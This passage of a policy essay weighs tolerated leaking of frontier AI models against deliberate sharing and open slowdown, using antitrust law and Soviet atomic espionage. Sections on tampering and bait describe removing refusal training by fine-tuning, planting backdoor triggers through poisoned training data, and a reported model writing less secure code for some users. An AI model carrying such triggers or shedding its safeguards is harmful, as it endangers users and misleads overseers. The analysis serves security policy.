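A lab that tolerated leaks for profit could hope for something commercial in return, such as a Chinese lab's know-how or a future market for its products. Unlike a state, which might make a broader bargain, it couldn't promise that the United States would ease its chip controls or keep its navy away from Taiwan. A Chinese company couldn't promise restraint by the Chinese army either, and it might have to hand over whatever it learned to the Chinese state.

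The lab's government might not know about the arrangement and could easily wreck it. An order like the one that led Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026 would end an unspoken understanding with a Chinese company, and the company might think the lab had broken the agreement.

The lab would keep whatever commercial benefit it got from the deal, while the country bore most of the loss of national security. A deal that benefited the lab could therefore harm the United States, even if the Chinese side kept to it perfectly.

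### Silent understandings and antitrust law

American labs could more plausibly have silent understandings with each other, since they already trade staff and gossip, but such understandings carry a legal risk. American law lets companies watch their competitors and adjust to what they do. Courts call this "mere interdependence", and *Tacit Agreement Under Sherman Act Section 1* (2017) explains that it is legal however much it restricts output or raises prices. An agreement can be illegal even if nobody writes it down. Guidance from the FTC, a federal agency that enforces competition law, says that an agreement on prices can be "inferred from conduct". One warning sign is competitors behaving alike without a legitimate business reason of their own. The guidance also lists research plans among the topics that may attract scrutiny if competitors discuss them.

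Two labs that separately neglect their security probably have little to fear from antitrust law, because saving money is an obvious reason for each to do so. Two labs that left gaps open that were cheap to fix, but only as long as the other did the same, would be harder to defend, because that condition would be evidence of an agreement. A plaintiff would still have to show that the arrangement harmed competition, which might be difficult if sharing secrets helped both labs improve their products. An understanding to slow down development would be easier to challenge.

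An alleged understanding of that kind has already led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, claiming they had illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs may struggle to show that agreeing with an essay amounts to a deal. Still, a few public statements were enough to bring a lawsuit, and internal emails about a secret understanding would give plaintiffs much more evidence.

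Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Law360 reports in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Fear of such scrutiny may deter labs from even useful cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) wants antitrust policy to address this problem.

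Labs that want to help each other can do so more safely in the open. Lawfare points out that an antitrust exemption already covers the sharing of cybersecurity information, and suggests it as a model for safety work. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption for AI safety but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company how it views the company's proposed plan. A lab could request a letter about joint safety tests, but requesting one about deliberate leaks would mean disclosing them.

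## What tolerated leakage costs in trust and control

A lab that deliberately shares its technology can choose who gets it. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), addressed to a US government commission on China, recommended this kind of access. A lab that leaves a leak open gives up most of the choices that deliberate sharing allows.

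| | Tolerated leakage | Deliberate sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Whoever finds the gap, and anyone they pass the technology to | Recipients the owner picks |
| What they receive | Whatever they can reach | What the owner selects |
| When | When the thief is ready, perhaps before the owner has tested the model | When the owner is ready |
| On what conditions | None | Whatever the two sides agree |
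| With which safeguards | Only those inside the copy, many of which a thief can remove | The owner's monitoring as well, if it runs the model itself |
| Can the owner withdraw it? | It can close the gap but can't recall a copy | It can cut off access to a model it hosts, but can't recall a copy |
| Does the owner get credit? | Only if the rival sees through the apparent accident | Yes, at least from the recipient |

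Choosing what to disclose mattered early in the atomic age. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its account of how it had built the bomb. Officials thought the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway, and they wanted to set a clear limit on what people could discuss. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. Officials had left out many sensitive details, but spies supplied some of them in about 10,000 pages that no American official had edited.

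A lab often has a working model before it has finished the protections around it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had recently held back new models because its misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, weren't good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Anyone who stole that model at the time could have used it more freely than most of Anthropic's employees could.

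Conditions on sharing a model only matter if someone enforces them. A recipient that promises not to use the model for weapons may break its promise, but the owner can then refuse to share the next model. The owner has no conditions to enforce against a thief, because the thief never agreed to any.

Deliberate sharing isn't always reversible either. An owner can't take back model weights it has handed over, any more than it can take back leaked ones. If it wants to be able to withdraw access, it has to run the model on its own machines and let the recipient send questions. A rival gives the owner less credit for tolerated leakage than for either kind of sharing, because when a leak passes for an accident, the rival attributes the gain to its own efforts.

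### Who else comes through the gap

A security gap left open for one rival is open to anyone else who finds it. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) names China as the main threat to American labs but adds that Russia's intelligence services could steal from them too. Smaller states and criminals could also get in if the gap were easy enough to use. If ten such groups each had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would find it is about 65%.

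If an owner made the gap so narrow that only the intended rival's spies could use it, the gap would look deliberate, so the owner would have to choose between letting in other intruders and leaving evidence of intent.

Even if only the intended rival gets in, the owner depends on that rival's security. If every holder of a copy has a 10% chance each year of losing it to somebody new, one thief has a 27% chance of losing it within three years. With three thieves, the chance that at least one loses its copy in that time is about 61%.

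Intruders may also find more than the owner meant to share. Lohn points out that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes the companies more attractive targets. Many of those flaws are in other people's software. A government that let China copy a model could therefore also give China, or a criminal gang, ways into hospitals and power companies that knew nothing about the arrangement.

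### Whether small thieves are harmless

Some people worry less about small thieves because the most capable models need so much computing power. This is a good argument where the danger comes from running a model at huge scale. A criminal gang with a stolen model couldn't run thousands of automated researchers around the clock, so it couldn't use the model to build the next generation of AI.

But some harmful tasks need little computing. At the running cost RAND estimated in 2024, a gang with a stolen model could generate 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, for under $500. The gang would probably run the model less efficiently than a big company, and newer models can cost more to run. Even at ten times the price, it would pay under $5,000 for that much help breaking into a company's network. It could rent suitable machines, or sell the model to somebody who already had them.

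A more ambitious version of the reply is that careful developers will still own most of the world's computing power and can use it to defend everyone else. That depends on whether defenders can act as fast as attackers, and Lohn says it isn't yet clear which side AI helps more. AI can help write patches for software flaws, but people still have to install them on systems they can't easily shut down. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to learn what the flaw was, and AI makes that quicker. A defender with a hundred times the attacker's computing power may still lose if the attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

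### Safeguards that stay behind

A thief who copies a model's weights gets only some of the lab's protections. The classifiers, the monitoring and the power to ban accounts stay on the lab's servers. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is copied with the weights, but the thief can remove it with further training. A gap in the model's knowledge is harder to undo, because the thief has to teach the model what it never learned.

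A lab that expects thieves to take its model would therefore have to make it safe even in the hands of someone trying to make it dangerous, which is much harder than making it safe to sell. If the lab succeeded, the model might also be less useful to honest customers, for instance because it had never learned about computer security.

A thief with lasting access to a lab's network could copy a new model on the day its training ended, before the lab knew what the model could do. Some people argue that whoever first trains a dangerous model is a greater concern than a thief, because the thief will always be a step behind, but this assumes that the thief takes an old model.

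### Tampering

An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to change it. Copying and changing require different permissions, which a careful lab keeps separate, but an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may have both. Arnold warns of sabotage as well as theft, citing the Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris, which describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

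A subtler saboteur would leave the lab running and plant a trigger, a phrase or situation that makes the model behave differently. According to Lohn, American researchers have found that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant one. In the best-known of these experiments, which Anthropic published in 2025, the models were fairly small and the trigger only made them produce gibberish. A trigger that made a frontier model write insecure code for one customer would be harder to plant but also harder to notice, because the model would behave normally in ordinary tests.

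Tolerating the intruder makes such sabotage harder to catch. The security team would have to overlook the intrusion or be told to leave it alone, so nobody would be checking what the intruder had changed. The lab could compare its weights with a verified copy stored separately, but this wouldn't reveal a fault that had entered through the training data. Labs also use their models to help build the next ones, so a fault could spread to later models. A leak meant to bring two rivals level might leave the owner with a worse model than the thief's.

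### What spies did for the Soviet bomb

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of secrets leaking during a race for a powerful technology. The American government didn't knowingly tolerate the spying, so the case can't show how a tolerated leak would work, but it does show how much stolen secrets helped a capable rival and what happened when the theft became public.

The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb from two Manhattan Project physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet programme two to three years. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, so by that estimate it would otherwise have happened in 1951 or 1952. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it fits the fact that Soviet physicists were among the best in the world and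 would have built a bomb within a few years anyway.

Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions in *Red Cloud at Dawn* whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked what they received, partly because American counterintelligence might have planted it. The programme's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed, so it helped that two spies had supplied the same design. Gordin concedes that the stolen data "surely saved much uncertainty". Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so Holloway is probably right that the spies saved some time. But the two historians are partly describing different benefits, since stolen data can spare a programme the risk of a long delay even if the programme finishes no sooner than expected.

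Certainty can also change how a state behaves. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, and John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, who studied the KGB's records, think one reason was his belief that the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If so, catching up made the Soviet Union bolder, the opposite of what a government would want if it let a rival catch up to calm it.

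The case most relevant to trust is that of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who gave the Soviet Union a tiny sample of uranium-235 and information about a Canadian reactor. His spying came to light in 1946, when governments were discussing whether to put atomic energy under international control. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who have studied those negotiations for lessons about AI, suggest that the affair may have reduced the chances of an agreement. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the United States and the Soviet Union had many other reasons to distrust each other and might have failed to agree anyway.

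The theft of a leading AI model would probably cause real outrage, as does finding an unexpected spy in a very sensitive place. Sceptics could object that governments expect to be spied on and that their outrage is mostly for show, but that is true only of spies they have already allowed for.

### What carries over to AI

The Soviet case suggests that controlling materials does not make controlling information less important. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the poorer ore available to the Soviet Union made a uranium bomb slow and expensive. The stolen design let the Soviet Union use plutonium, which it could make from that ore. Stolen training methods could similarly help China get more out of the limited number of advanced chips it can obtain.

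It also took very few people. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce, though several had senior positions.

Holloway's estimate of two to three years saved doesn't apply to AI. A bomb design is only a set of instructions, and the Soviet Union still needed reactors, factories and four years of work to use it. A stolen model works as soon as the thief has the chips to run it. But the American lead in AI is also much shorter than its nuclear lead in 1945. Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A theft can't save three years for a rival that is less than a year behind, but saving six months could wipe out most of the lead.

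Soviet scientists also couldn't steal the experience of the people who had built the bomb. Staff experience may protect AI labs less. Lohn observes that organisations are now writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and a thief can copy those records too.

A tolerated leak would probably do more political damage than the atomic case suggests. When Nunn May's spying came out, Americans could blame him and the Soviet Union, but if a tolerated leak came out, they would also have to ask which of their own leaders had allowed it.

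### Allies who share secrets

Nunn May and Fuchs had come to the atomic project through Britain. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Suspicion of Britain's security was only part of the reason, but the law shows how quickly a state can cut off even a close ally once it wants to keep a technology to itself.

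The Netherlands and Japan limit what their companies can sell to Chinese chip makers, in part because Washington asked them to, and those companies lose business as a result. If it emerged that Washington had let China take the AI models that the limits were supposed to delay, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have a grievance and little reason to keep asking their companies to accept the losses.

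Allies also warn each other about hacking. If a British agency told Washington that Chinese hackers were inside an American lab, officials who wanted the leak to continue would have to ignore the warning. The British would notice that nothing had happened. They might blame incompetence, but they would still hesitate to share a source they had risked a great deal to protect.

### Staff told to guard what their leaders let go

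Arnold wants people who work on the riskiest models to go through federal vetting, continuous security training and programmes for detecting disloyal insiders. Many staff would accept this only because they believed it kept the technology safe. If their leaders were letting the same technology leak to rivals, the staff would have given up privacy and convenience for nothing.

The security team would also get in the way, because a good team finds gaps and closes them. An executive who wanted one left open would have to keep refusing reasonable requests. After enough refusals, capable security engineers would leave, which would weaken security across the whole lab.

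When the leak came to light, investigators unaware of the decision would look for a spy. They would probably start with employees who had ties to China, most or all of them innocent. The United States has made a damaging mistake of this kind before. Early in the Cold War, it deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, over unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

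An engineer who learned that the company's leaders were helping a rival for the sake of balance could decide to help it further, and the leaders would find it awkward to explain why only they were entitled to do that. Ted Hall, who was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944, also justified his spying by the international balance of power.

Punishing such an engineer might also be awkward. American codebreakers identified Hall, but the government never prosecuted him because it was unwilling to reveal that it could read Soviet messages. Officials hiding a leak they had tolerated would have a similar reason to avoid a trial, because the defence could demand the lab's security records.

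### Promises to the public

AI companies ask the public for electricity, water and lenient rules. Lohn argues that Congress and taxpayers should in return "demand assurances that AI developers can protect the technology". A company that gave such assurances while knowingly leaving a security gap open would be deceiving the people paying for its data centres. It could also be deceiving investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Any listed company that misleads shareholders about a serious known risk could face a fraud case.

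Hiding things from the public can weaken security. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut off the money. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the project's security staff kept the secret from politicians and the American public but failed to keep out Soviet spies. Officials hiding a tolerated leak would likewise have to mislead Congress and the public while watching the intruder, and the first task would take time from the second.

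The damage would also outlast the leak. Much of AI safety policy depends on companies reporting honestly on tests and incidents that outsiders can't fully check. If one company were caught lying about a leak, legislators would have less reason to believe any AI company about anything else, including a true report that a model was safe.

### A leak that turns out to be bait

Rivals have their own reasons for distrust. When some of Anthropic's source code leaked in the spring of 2026, readers found a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy its product. Lohn told the commission that the Chinese would have noticed it. Anthropic was entitled to defend itself, but a Chinese company that finds an American model easy to copy now has a specific reason to wonder whether the copy has been poisoned.

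A thief can run a stolen model and see at once whether it writes good code. But running the model can't prove that it contains no hidden trigger, because the thief doesn't know what would set one off. Lohn describes Chinese officials as acutely aware that developers can build a worldview, and perhaps a trigger, into an AI system. The security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote less secure code when users said they were working for Tibetans or Uighurs.

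This suspicion could turn a generous leak into a source of conflict. If Beijing used a stolen American model in a military system and the model failed during a crisis, Beijing could easily take the failure for sabotage, even if it were an ordinary fault of the kind every large model has. And if Chinese engineers found a real trap in one leaked model, they would treat the next leak as a trap too, and perhaps even an official offer of safety research.

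Tolerating theft would also make an honest agreement on hacking harder to reach, because a state that can steal models without consequences has little reason to bargain that ability away. Lohn remembers people hoping, around the time of a 2015 meeting between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, that China might stop hacking companies for commercial gain, but hears much less optimism now.

### Slowing down in the open

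People who want a less frantic race can also argue for one in public. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides' compliance could be verified.

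*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law to put some of this into effect. Labs would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and let the evaluators in. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Labs would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei rejects a general pause and wants to keep export controls on chips while talking to China about safety. He also praises the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

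Anthropic announced at the same time that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and be presenting a natural break as a delay, and outsiders can't yet rule that out. But if the account is accurate, Anthropic gave up time in a close race partly to make its weights harder to steal, which is the opposite of tolerating leaks on purpose.

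An open slowdown also narrows the American lead, and Leavy (2026) criticised the September proposal on those grounds in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But unlike theft, a six-week delay gives China no model, and it shortens the lead by at most six weeks. The reduction may be smaller, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*. If half of China's progress came from copying, a three-month American slowdown would also slow China by about six weeks, so the lead would shrink by only about six weeks.

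A theft would also take away time the leader could have spent making AI safer, as in Levin's example of two countries racing. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), part of Amodei's answer to worries about China is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That holds only while the labs can keep the advantage.

Open pacing may still achieve too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, and so would probably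 require a deal with China.

No such deal exists, and the domestic part isn't law either. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. According to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, American legislation has largely stalled, and although the new Democratic majority in Congress may take it up in January 2027, the White House may resist.

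These are serious obstacles, but a silent leak doesn't remove them. If inspectors can't yet verify that China has slowed down, Washington certainly couldn't verify it by letting China steal a model. A public slowdown at least gives Beijing restraint it can recognise, which is part of why Lifland favours an early pause. The evaluators and the hotline could provide some of the reassurance that a leak is supposed to give, without passing on the technology.

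Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead, so his plan would not satisfy an official who thinks the danger is an American monopoly on powerful AI. That official would still have a motive to let a model leak. The official could instead argue for sharing the model with chosen countries under agreed conditions, but would then have to persuade Congress and the public, who might well say no.
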